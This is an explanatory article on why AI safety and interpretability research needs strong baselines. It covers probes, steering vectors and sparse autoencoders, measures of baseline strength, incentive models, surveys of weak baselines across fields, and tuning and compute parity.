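# Requiring strong baselines in AI safety and interpretability research: norms and incentives

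## What a strong baseline is

In machine learning, a baseline is an existing or simpler method that researchers run on the same task as a new method to see how much the new one adds. AI safety research produces many new methods, such as detectors for false or dishonest answers, techniques for changing how a model behaves, and tools for describing what a neural network computes internally. Readers can judge a new method's score only by comparing it with another score. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of research that tries to explain the inner workings of neural networks, have argued openly about which comparison is right since simple methods beat one of the field's most popular techniques in several tests published in 2025.

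Suppose a team builds a detector that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on its way from prompt to answer) and flags false answers. The detector scores 0.90 on AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random false answer above a random true one. Guessing would score 0.50 and a perfect detector 1.0. The team compares its detector with guessing but not with an off-the-shelf text classifier, which could have been trained on the same labelled answers in an afternoon and would have scored 0.86. The team has good evidence that false answers are detectable, but very little that its own design is the reason, because the classifier would have achieved most of the same improvement over guessing.

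Real margins can be thinner than that. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, predicted which responses contained hallucinations (invented content) from four pieces of information, including the length of the response and the model's confidence, and reached an AUROC of 0.858. Length alone reached 0.843. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) similarly found that in question answering, the average length of several answers to the same question matched or beat elaborate detectors on several datasets. The length of a single answer did less well, averaging 0.671 on a Llama model where perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under the model, averaged 0.784. A simple baseline can therefore be a weak one, so researchers have to try more than one.

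### Which comparison tests which claim

Authors can set a new method beside several different things, and each comparison supports a different claim.

| Comparison | What the team runs | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial predictor | A rule that learns almost nothing, such as always guessing the commonest class | The method has learned something |
| Simple baseline | A simpler kind of model on the same task | The added complexity is necessary |
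| State-of-the-art comparison | The best existing methods of similar complexity | The method improves on earlier work |
| Ablation | The new method with one component removed | That component contributes |
| Random control | The same method on something with no learned structure, such as a network with random weights | The result depends on what the network learned |

In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) hold that a new deep learning method needs an ablation, a simple baseline and a state-of-the-art comparison. A paper with only two of the three can still mislead. The invented team might show that removing any part of its detector lowers the score to 0.87, and that rival detectors of the same kind reach 0.85. Both findings would be true, but the paper would still omit the simple baseline, the classifier that scores 0.86.

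A trivial predictor is the weakest baseline, and its score depends on the measure. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes a rule that gives every response the majority label. If 95 answers in 100 are true, that rule is right 95% of the time, yet its AUROC is 0.50. Another rule labels every response a hallucination, so it catches every hallucination. A team could make the first rule look like a working detector by reporting only accuracy, and the second by reporting only the share of hallucinations caught. Beating such a rule is a low bar in any case, and *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for yes-or-no prediction, points out that a win over a simple dummy classifier can provide no information.

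"Baseline" has an unrelated meaning in some attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. There it means a reference input, such as the all-black image that *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) recommends as a starting point.

### Putting a number on strength

Ellington and colleagues, who went on to apply the measure to published papers in the natural sciences, define the strength of a simple baseline as a ratio:

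strength = (baseline score − trivial score) / (new method's score − trivial score)

For the invented detector, this is (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9, so the omitted classifier recovers 90% of the gain over guessing. For the chest X-ray study, with 0.50 as the floor, length alone recovers 0.343 / 0.358, or about 96%.

A value of 0 or below means the baseline does no better than the trivial predictor, 1 means it matches the new method, and anything above 1 means it beats the new method. The formula also works for metrics where lower is better, such as prediction error, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. It works only if the new method beats the trivial predictor.

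Ellington and colleagues warn that the ratio's value depends on the choice of trivial predictor. Suppose that, in the invented case, a fixed rule, "treat longer answers as more likely to be false", already scores 0.80, and the team takes this rule as the floor. The classifier's strength falls to 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6, although no system has changed. The ratio is also unstable when its denominator is small. If the new method scores 0.52 and the baseline 0.55, the strength is 2.5, although neither system does much better than chance (0.50). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, point out the same instability in a ratio of this form used to measure how much of a behaviour some part of a network accounts for.

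A new method can still be useful when the ratio is near 1. At an AUROC of 0.86 the classifier puts 14 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, and at 0.90 the new detector gets 10 wrong. That is over a quarter fewer mistakes, which may matter a great deal if each one is serious. The new method may also take less time to run. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, ranks them by AUROC and separately analyses the time each takes to prepare its inputs, train and run. The new method may also do better on out-of-distribution data, meaning data of a different kind from the training data, where a classifier that had learned to rely on answer length could fail badly.

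A method that only matches a baseline's predictive performance may still offer more insight. Ellington and colleagues accept that predictive performance doesn't measure a method's interpretability or scientific value, but they regard it as the foundation for anything else a paper derives. A near-tie mostly shifts the burden of proof. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019) gives "Simpler is better" as the rule for ties, and authors who want an exception on grounds of cost, robustness or insight can reasonably be expected to measure that advantage for both the baseline and their own method.

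### What makes a baseline strong

A strong baseline is a well-chosen method, competently implemented and tuned with about as much effort as the new method. It uses the same information and is evaluated on the same test.

A strong baseline must first be a method that can do well on the task, because careful implementation can't make up for a poor choice of method. *Bellwethers* (2017), a paper on transfer learning, says a baseline should be simple to describe and implement, and should often come close to the state of the art. Authors can choose a baseline that is simple but performs poorly. According to *Stronger Baseline Models* (2024), research on prediction in healthcare often uses linear models as baselines, and their assumption of linearity often makes them weak enough to dismiss easily. The paper's candidates for strong baselines are still simple: logistic regression and generalised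 additive models with standard optimisation techniques, along with decision trees.

Outsiders find it hard to check whether a baseline was implemented well, because a faulty implementation and a weak method can produce the same poor results. For example, a classifier that takes activations as input can fail only because the activations came from an unhelpful layer of the network. Researchers normally search for the best layer when such a classifier is their main method, and a competent baseline requires the same search. Equal tuning applies this standard to every other setting. *Ten Quick Tips for Deep Learning in Biology* (2021) warns that comparing one method at its default settings with another that has been carefully optimised can lead to false conclusions.

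Comparing methods on equal information is particularly difficult in interpretability. Suppose that a tool reads a model's activations and recovers a fact the model was hiding. If the model would have revealed the fact when asked directly, the result doesn't show that the tool adds anything, and researchers can't rule this out unless they also ask the model. *Pando* (2026) is a benchmark designed to address this problem. It trains models to make decisions according to a known decision tree, and controls whether they learn to explain those decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. It also fixes the number of queries, and scores an interpretability method only by how much it improves predictions of the model's behaviour on new cases over black-box baselines, which use only inputs and outputs.

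The last condition, the same test, means using the same data, data split and experimental conditions. A common way to break this condition is to copy a rival method's score from its paper. Ellington and colleagues acknowledge that their use of the strength ratio is open to this objection, because they compare their baselines with the reported scores of deep learning methods without rerunning those methods.

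### The methods in competition

Prompting and fine-tuning are the two most familiar standard tools for detecting or changing something in a language model, and neither requires examining the model's internals. Prompting means writing an instruction or question in ordinary language, such as "Reply politely" or "Is this answer false?" Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights, the numbers set during training.

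A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a labelled property. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a prediction. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property that a weighted sum can extract. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe's accuracy alone cannot show whether the model uses that information.

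Steering changes behaviour by altering activations while the model runs. A common recipe is the difference in means. Researchers average the activations at one layer over examples that show a behaviour, average them again over examples that lack it, and subtract:

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

Here h is the list of activations at that layer. When the model runs, researchers replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. For instance, applying this method to a set of requests that a model refuses and a matched set that it answers yields a direction that makes refusals more or less likely.

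Sparse autoencoders are more elaborate. The idea behind them, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

in which the d's are learned directions and almost all of the z's are zero. Training in the standard version minimises the error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the z's. Each unit of the autoencoder is called a latent, and researchers often read a latent as standing for one concept, after inspecting the texts on which it is most active. The numbers are large. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders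 with 73,728 latents, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time.

Sparse autoencoders are attractive because nobody has to name the concepts beforehand, whereas a probe or a difference in means needs labelled examples of the concept. But a latent can also serve as a detector or a steering direction, so sparse autoencoders compete directly with the simpler tools on any downstream task (a task that people can state and score without mentioning interpretability, such as catching harmful requests). Barez and colleagues observe that researchers have nonetheless tended to evaluate the tools by different measures, judging sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity, and steering vectors by the change in behaviour.

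### Scoring without an answer key

Researchers can test a false-answer detector against answers that people have labelled, but interpretability usually has no such answer key because nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether explanations of a network's mechanisms have an objective ground truth. Several explanations may fit the same causal evidence, and calling a unit a "borzoi detector" is partly a human choice about how to describe it. Using earlier research as the answer key creates other problems. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) discusses AI systems that carry out interpretability research and are graded on whether they replicate published analyses. Those analyses can be subjective or incomplete, and a system may have memorised them.

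One solution is to build an artificial problem with a known answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does this for simple images, tables and time series. Korznikov and colleagues did it for sparse autoencoders. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, mixed about 20 of them into each data point, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and sparsity. In the more realistic version, where some features are far rarer than others, all four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% and the others still found almost none. Real features may be less randomly arranged, so these percentages may not carry over to language models.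 The gap between how well the autoencoders reconstructed the data and how many true features they found is still worrying, because researchers can measure only reconstruction on a real model.

When there is no answer key, a random control can partly substitute for one. For linear probes, researchers can retrain the same probe on randomly assigned labels. The accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones, called selectivity, indicates how much of the probe's success comes from the activations and how much from its capacity to fit any labels. For sparse autoencoders, Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest on real activations. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their latents, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. The partly random ones also scored 0.69 against 0.72 on matching single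 latents to labelled concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to a model's knowledge.

Reported alone, the 0.90 would look like strong evidence that the latents are meaningful. Next to the 0.87, it is better evidence that the test is easy to pass. The result counts more clearly against the tests than against the autoencoders, which may have learned real structure that these scores don't capture. One of the three controls, "soft-frozen", is also less random than its name suggests. It lets each direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity to the random starting point stays at 0.8 or above, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. That is enough to learn a good deal of real structure, so the two versions with a fully frozen part are cleaner controls.

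## Why authors neglect baselines: novelty bias and the pursuit of top scores

The invented team with the false-answer detector could have trained the missing text classifier in an afternoon, so lack of time is a poor explanation for leaving it out. Critics of machine learning research usually point to incentives instead, and their argument rests on four premises:

- Reviewers reward new methods and winning margins.
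- Effort spent on the baseline can only shrink the margin.
- Reviewers can't cheaply check how well an author tuned the baseline.
- Papers that report no improvement are hard to publish.

If all four are true, authors improve their chances of acceptance by leaving the baseline weak. They can do this without intending to deceive anyone, by stopping work on the baseline once their own method is ahead.

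### The author's choice in numbers

Every number in the following model is invented. Suppose that reviewers accept 60% of papers that show a margin over the baseline and 20% of papers that don't. An author has a method that beats an untuned baseline, and honest tuning of the baseline would erase the margin 40% of the time. The honest author's chance of acceptance is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44

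An author who neglects the baseline always has a margin to show. Reviewers notice the neglect with probability q, and then accept the paper only 10% of the time, which gives

(1 − q) × 0.6 + q × 0.1 = 0.6 − 0.5q

Neglect therefore pays unless q exceeds 0.32. Reviewers would have to catch about one neglected baseline in three before honesty became the better bet.

In general, let a be the acceptance rate for papers with a margin over the baseline, b the rate for papers without one, and c the rate when reviewers notice that the baseline was neglected. Let e be the chance that honest tuning erases the margin, and q the chance that reviewers notice neglect. Relative to a, honest tuning lowers the chance of acceptance by e(a − b) and neglect lowers it by q(a − c), so the two reductions are equal when q = e(a − b)/(a − c).

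| Change to the invented numbers | Value of q above which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Honest tuning erases the margin 70% of the time | 0.56 |
| Honest tuning erases the margin 10% of the time | 0.08 |
| Reviewers reject every paper whose neglect they notice | 0.27 |
| Reviewers accept 40% of papers without a margin | 0.16 |
| A rejected paper gets a second try, unchanged, with new reviewers | 0.39 |

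The temptation is greatest for authors whose methods have little real advantage. Harsher punishment has a limited effect, since even certain rejection only lowers the threshold to 0.27. The threshold would fall to zero if reviewers accepted papers equally often with and without a margin. The last row reflects Lipton and Steinhardt's observation in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that rejecting a flawed paper doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the flaws, or even notice them, in the next round of review.

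The model does not account for the time an author saves by skipping the baseline, which encourages neglect, or the embarrassment of being refuted later, which discourages it. It also assumes that authors choose to neglect baselines, though many may never consciously make that choice.

### How common weak baselines are

This complaint dates back to at least 2009, when *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues) examined a decade of work on ad hoc retrieval, the task of ranking documents by their relevance to a new query. It tabulated scores from papers at SIGIR (1998–2008) and CIKM (2004–2008) on test collections from TREC, a series of shared evaluations in which many teams run their systems on the same documents and queries. A companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), puts the number of papers at 108. Many of them reported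 a higher score for the new technique than for a baseline, often with a claim of statistical significance.

The gains didn't produce an upward trend in scores on the ad hoc collections over the decade. Baselines often scored below the median of the systems originally entered at TREC, and only three papers reported an ad hoc score above the best automatic entry's. Terrier, a publicly available search system, beat all but four of the results published on one of the collections after its release in 2005. Little room for improvement could also explain the flat trend, but not why authors kept starting from baselines below the median. Armstrong and colleagues found that scores did keep rising on one TREC task, a kind of web search.

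*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines the baselines used in research on machine learning for the equations that describe fluids, where the main selling point is speed. McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every article, up to April 2023, that compared the speed of a learned solver with that of a standard numerical method. Of the 82 they found, 76 claimed that the learned solver was faster. They checked those 76 against two rules. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver can also run faster if it gives up some accuracy, and the standard method must be an efficient one for the equation in question. Sixty articles (79%) broke at least one rule.

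They then repeated the comparisons in ten articles with a stronger baseline, and in seven cases the baseline beat the learned solver. For the most-cited article in the review, the speed-up fell from as much as a thousandfold to sevenfold. The ten were mostly well-known articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. Across the 76 articles, however, those with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements, which suggests that a very large speed-up is a reason to check the baseline.

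Results from 2026 surveys are more mixed. In *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, Yang and Wang (2026) applied the same approach to a neighbouring field, in which software decides where to put material in a structure to make it, say, as stiff as possible. For one learned method, published timings implied a 134-fold speed-up. When Yang and Wang ran both original programs on one machine, the speed-up was 78.6-fold. It fell to 18.6-fold with an efficient implementation of the same classical algorithm, and to 3.47-fold when they also stopped that program as soon as its design was as good as the learned one. They chose the stopping point after the runs, which gives the classical program its best case. Of six other methods whose code they could run, two kept their advantage, one kept a smaller advantage, one lost to the classical program, and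 two couldn't be compared properly.

Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on graph learning, which applies neural networks to data about connected items such as molecules or citations. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a score another paper had already published for the same method. This figure may overstate the problem, because a paper with many results has many chances to include a bad one, Ritzert didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and some of the mismatched scores may come from different test conditions. On the worst dataset, 29.6% of individual results fell significantly below a published score for the same method. The gaps were often large. In 38.5% of cases, using the better published score would have closed at least half of the distance between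 the method and the best known result.

### Testing the four premises

Most of the evidence that reviewers reward novelty and wins is testimony from insiders. Lipton and Steinhardt write that peer review in machine learning "places a premium on technical novelty", and Lipton recalls a colleague advising him, early in his doctorate, to add equations to a paper because reviewers find them convincing. Sculley and colleagues (2018) warned that empirical rigour might not have kept pace with empirical progress, and blamed a research culture "that emphasizes wins". Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, quotes them and adds that a win is almost a prerequisite for publication at a top retrieval conference. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a call for the publication of negative results, argue that reviewers use improved scores as a stand-in for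 significance, relevance and novelty, which they are told to judge but find hard to gauge. They also admit that some of their own papers were rejected by reviewers for lacking competitive results.

Published results do favor new methods. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class so that a classifier can learn it better. Of 69 studies that propose a method, 68 report their own as the best overall. A method that leads in one study ranks below the new proposal in every later study that includes it. The one study that found no advantage over simple baselines was a preprint, and it was also the only one with a protocol registered in advance. This pattern fits the premise, but it doesn't show that reviewers caused it. It would also appear if authors never submitted their failures, or if they kept adjusting experiments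 until their own method won.

The second premise, that work on the baseline can only shrink the margin, follows almost directly from arithmetic. In Lin's example from neural retrieval, one paper reported an average precision of 0.2971 for its new model and 0.2865 for an older query-expansion method, but the older method scored 0.2973 when Lin tuned his own version. There are exceptions. In a second experiment, Lin's more extensive tuning lowered the baseline's score from 0.2991 to 0.2956, apparently through overfitting. A new method that builds on the baseline may also improve along with it, although Lin points to evidence that techniques that help a weak baseline often fail to help a strong one. The two learned methods that kept their advantage in Yang and Wang's tests show that an author with a good method has little to fear from a fair comparison.

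Reviewers have trouble judging how well authors tuned a baseline. Yang and Wang used two language models to assess 28 published speed claims, and a third to settle disagreements. This process found 8 claims that lacked evidence of equal design quality, while Yang and Wang counted 11 in their own review. They were auditing comparisons as a research project and had more time than a reviewer has. Only 7 of the 28 claims came with a link to public code, so a sceptical reviewer could rarely have rerun the experiment. Selective journals miss weak comparisons too. When Ellington and colleagues used a language model to build baselines for 36 deep learning results from *Nature*, *Science* and journals in the *Nature* and *Cell* families, the typical automatic baseline matched or beat the published score in 12 cases.

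Some checks are easy, however, and reviewers still don't insist on them. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* scores each study on seven points that take authors little effort and that a reviewer can verify from the paper alone. The median study meets three of them, and the median has risen only from three before 2010 to four since 2021. Armstrong and colleagues similarly remarked on how readily reviewers accepted demonstrably weak results. Ritzert found fewer outdated scores on a group of datasets with a maintained public leaderboard, which suggests that convenience matters, although datasets also differ in other ways.

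Checking baselines is also becoming easier. Ellington and colleagues' system wrote scripts that could each run for at most 30 minutes, without a graphics processor. Not all of their baselines were simple in the usual sense, since 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a valid score used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. That may not matter much to a reviewer who only wants to know whether an easier method would have worked.

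The best evidence on null results comes from McGreivy and Hakim. In a random sample of articles on machine learning for such equations, 232 abstracts mentioned good or bad experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only good results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones. McGreivy and Hakim also compared the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard solvers with 60 on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique known to be slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem. Relative speed or computation appeared in the abstracts of 80% of the first group but only 8% of the second, and only 12% of the second group reported it anywhere in the article. McGreivy and Hakim accept that this is evidence of reporting bias, not proof. Physics-informed networks have other attractions, so speed may have seemed irrelevant in those articles, but it is hard to attribute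 the whole gap to that.

Karl and colleagues point out that researchers can more easily publish a paper showing that somebody else's established method fails than one showing that their own new method does. The team that could most easily report that its new method does no better than a baseline therefore has the least reason to do so, and the correction has to wait until an outsider repeats the work with a proper baseline. Some workshops, such as *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!* at the NeurIPS conference, invite both kinds of negative result.

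### Incentives specific to safety and interpretability

The surveys of search engines, fluids, structures, graphs and rare classes make similar habits in interpretability plausible, but they do not measure them there. The most direct evidence for interpretability is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a forum post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The team describes a strong bias toward "exciting" and "fancy" techniques among interpretability researchers, itself included, and thinks this often leads to poor decisions. It describes the appeal of these techniques as intellectual satisfaction, which would lead researchers to neglect simple methods even if no reviewer cared about novelty.

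Interpretability also has measures of success that don't apply to competing methods from outside the field. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by reconstruction error and sparsity. A linear probe or a well-written prompt doesn't reconstruct activations, so these measures can only compare sparse autoencoders with each other. A researcher could improve on the best published design, compare it fairly with every earlier one, and never learn whether a probe would have been enough. In retrieval, by contrast, the stronger systems had scores on the same collections, and authors only had to look them up.

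In hindsight, the team thinks it would have progressed much faster with measurable tasks to guide it. It had hoped that sparse autoencoders could provide an interpretable representation of any activation. Six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential paper on the technique, it felt it had learned little about whether they could. It had found designs with lower reconstruction error, but it couldn't say how low the error had to be or what a given error implied about an autoencoder's uses. This is one team's recollection, and its members had by then changed direction and were recommending that others do the same. But they were describing their own mistakes, which makes the account more credible than a similar complaint from a rival group would be.

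Forum publication both strengthens and weakens the incentive to run good baselines. Anyone can post a null result without persuading a referee, so in the model, acceptance is certain with or without a margin. If peer review were the main cause of weak baselines, forum posts should have better ones than conference papers do. But no referee can demand a missing comparison, so q depends on whether a knowledgeable reader comments. Authors are also still rewarded with attention, and a surprising new technique probably attracts more of it than one that only ties with logistic regression. None of the surveys described above includes forum posts, so we can't tell from them which effect is larger.

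Career incentives may also discourage authors from running strong baselines. McGreivy and Hakim argue that jobs and promotions in scientific machine learning depend on the assumption that machine learning is useful to science, which discourages researchers from questioning it. Specialists in a particular interpretability technique could face the same pressure. The DeepMind team did reduce its work on sparse autoencoders and publicly explain why, but a team in a large laboratory can change subjects more easily than a doctoral student halfway through a thesis.

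### Ignorance, cost, missing code and optimism

Authors may also neglect baselines for reasons that have little to do with rewards. McGreivy and Hakim consider ignorance an important reason, especially when authors chose an inefficient solver. Machine learning researchers often lack expertise in numerical methods, numerical analysts publish few benchmarks to guide them, and even experienced specialists can struggle to predict which method will perform best on a given equation.

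A single weak source of baseline results can mislead many careful researchers. *TabZilla*, a benchmark for tabular data, came with precomputed scores that understated what the baselines could do. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025) lists five later studies that compared their methods only with those scores. Reusing them saved the researchers work, but nothing suggests that they knew the scores were too low.

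Ignorance is a less convincing excuse once warnings have circulated. By October 2018, the 2009 retrieval paper had over 130 citations, yet Lin still easily found new papers with weak baselines. He claimed only that such papers existed, because he hadn't repeated the survey.

Limited resources are a good explanation for some omissions. Lipton and Steinhardt cite the 2012 paper that made neural networks dominant in image recognition. It combined several techniques without testing each separately, but its results were so important, and its experiments so resource-intensive, that waiting for the extra tests may not have been worthwhile. In many other cases, they say, better practice takes only a few more days of experiments and more careful writing. Limited resources are least convincing as a reason to omit simple baselines, which usually require the fewest resources of any experiment in a paper.

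*Recent Advances and Trends in Research Paper Recommender Systems* (2025), a survey of systems that suggest articles to researchers, found that 93% of works with three or more baselines also included an ablation or a test of different configurations, compared with only 21% of works with fewer than three. This pattern looks more like a shortage of time, resources or training than an effort to protect a reported lead over other systems. Authors concerned only with protecting that lead would skip the baselines but could safely run ablations, which don't involve a competitor. The survey also found that only 12.7% of works made no comparison with another system, and half of those relied entirely on qualitative evaluation. Complete omission is thus fairly unusual, but weak baselines are harder to count.

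Missing code mainly affects comparisons with the state of the art. According to Yang and Wang's summary, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 neural recommendation methods and could reproduce only 7 with reasonable effort. An author who can't run a rival's system has a fair reason to omit it or copy its published score. But missing code doesn't excuse omitting a linear probe, because authors can train one without anyone else's code.

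Honest optimism is the hardest explanation to separate from incentives, because both bias authors in the same direction. Lin suspects confirmation bias and says he is not accusing anyone of misconduct. McGreivy and Hakim likewise describe well-intentioned people who look for ways machine learning could help science and are less interested in the ways it doesn't. Errors that mostly favor the new method don't reveal a motive either. Authors know their own method best, so haste and ignorance also tend to weaken the baseline more.

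Cases where authors already had the less flattering result are more informative. McGreivy and Hakim found three articles that compared the new method with a weaker baseline in the abstract and a stronger one in the results section or an appendix. Ignorance, cost and missing code can't explain that choice, because the authors had already run the better comparison. Together with the gap in reporting between winners and losers, this suggests that incentives more clearly influence which results authors emphasise than which experiments they run.

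Authors with no career to protect can also neglect baselines. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that many papers written by AI agents compare mainly with older or easier baselines. One agent's paper on data cleaning closely resembled an earlier method, *ShapleyPipe*, but neither cited it nor compared with it. The agents may have picked up the habit from human papers in their training data, but the missing citation in the data-cleaning paper suggests that its agent simply never found the earlier work.

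## Tuning parity and compute matching

An author who wants to treat a baseline fairly still has to decide what equal effort means. Effort can be measured in attempts, labelled examples or computer time, and two methods that match on one measure can differ greatly on another.

### Four quantities to equalise

| Quantity | What to count | Name for equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Search over settings | The configurations a team tries before it picks one, and the range it picks from | Tuning parity |
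| Labelled data and other supervision | Labelled examples, human judgements and anything else that tells a method the right answer | Supervision parity |
| Training compute | The computing cost of one training run | Compute matching in training |
| Compute in use | The computing cost of each answer or prediction afterwards | Compute matching in use |

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose and that aren't learned in training. Examples are the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the layer from which a probe reads activations, and the strength α of a steering vector.

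Two methods can get the same number of tuning trials but unequal training time. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) gave two text classifiers 50 random trials each. The logistic regression took 1.56 seconds to train on a CPU, and the neural network took 39 seconds on a GPU. The neural network therefore got 25 times as much training time, enough for 1,250 trials of the logistic regression, and ran on faster hardware.

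Probes and prompts are also hard to compare on equal terms because they need different resources. Training a probe to flag false answers takes labelled answers and a short training run, but the finished probe adds almost no compute per answer. Prompting a model to check each answer needs neither labels nor training, but it requires an extra model run every time. Strict supervision parity would mean withholding the labels, and the probe can't be trained without them.

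The amount of labelled data also affects how strong a baseline looks. When Ellington and colleagues built their automatic baselines for nine scientific tasks without using the papers' text, their median strength was 0.82 with all the training rows, 0.80 with half and 0.62 with a tenth. With only nine tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

### What extra trials are worth

Dodge and colleagues worked out how much a method's score should rise from search alone. Suppose a team tries n settings, drawn independently at random, and keeps the one with the best score V on validation data (held-out examples for comparing settings). The best of n scores is at most v only if all n scores are at most v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n scores are below v leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v. The expected best score is therefore

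E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

with the sum running over all possible scores v. For continuous scores the sum becomes an integral, the form in which *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) analyses it.

If two identical methods have scores spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.80 across settings, the formula reduces to 0.70 + 0.10 × n/(n + 1).

| Trials | Expected best score | Gain over one trial, in points |
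|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.783 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.791 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 0.795 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 0.798 | 4.8 |

If an author gives one copy 50 tuning trials and calls it the new method, and gives the other copy one trial and calls it the baseline, the paper will report a false gain of about 4.8 points. With a floor of 0.50, the baseline's strength is 0.25 / 0.298, or 0.84, although the two methods are the same.

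Removing most of this error takes little compute, since ten trials for the baseline would cut the false gain to 0.7 points. Unequal tuning inflates the gain most when the baseline is sensitive to its settings, because the false gain is proportional to the spread of the scores. If settings moved the score only between 0.75 and 0.76, the false gain would be under half a point.

A team that has already run a random search can estimate the whole curve without further experiments by replacing the true probability with the share of its trials that scored at or below v. The estimate is biased slightly downward for large n. For example, after 50 trials, the formula for n = 50 gives the best observed score a weight of only 1 − (49/50)⁵⁰, about 64%, and spreads the rest over lower scores. The formula assumes independent trials, so it doesn't apply when a researcher tunes by hand and learns from each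 attempt.

### Studies that repeated the tuning

Between 2017 and 2019, several teams tested whether unequal tuning explained published rankings. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM, a network design from 1997, with two newer designs: the recurrent highway network and NAS, which an automated search had found. All three had the same automatic tuner and the same number of parameters. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text.

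| Design | Best earlier result at similar size | After re-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. Melis and colleagues think the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more extensively, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". They can't rule out that their own set-up favoured the LSTM. But *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), which used a different training algorithm, independently reported that an ordinary LSTM could beat the state of the art.

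The tuner needed about 1,500 trials to get good results from one four-layer LSTM. Reusing settings from another dataset avoided that work but gave worse results. On a second dataset, WikiText-2, a one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with settings tuned on the Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned on WikiText-2 (lower is better). An author who copies a baseline's published settings to a new dataset may weaken the baseline by as much.

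In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven variants of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to generate images and a second learns to detect fakes. They tried 100 random settings for each variant on each of four datasets, then retrained the best setting in each case 50 times. Reproducing the work takes about 6.85 years on one graphics processor. They concluded that most variants reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that a "bad" variant tuned with a lot of compute can beat a "good" one tuned with little.

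Their results support the claim about budgets better than the claim about similar scores. One newer variant, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average score than the non-saturating GAN, an original design, on all four datasets. The margin was negligible on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8, where lower is better) but large on celebrity faces (41.3 against 55.0). Tuning can explain many published gains, but not all of them.

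A fixed number of trials also favours methods with fewer settings, because the search covers their possible values more thoroughly. Lucic and colleagues consider this fair, since anyone who uses the method will have to do the same search. A follow-up, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018), found that an extra component sometimes helped, but made the search less efficient because it added a setting to tune.

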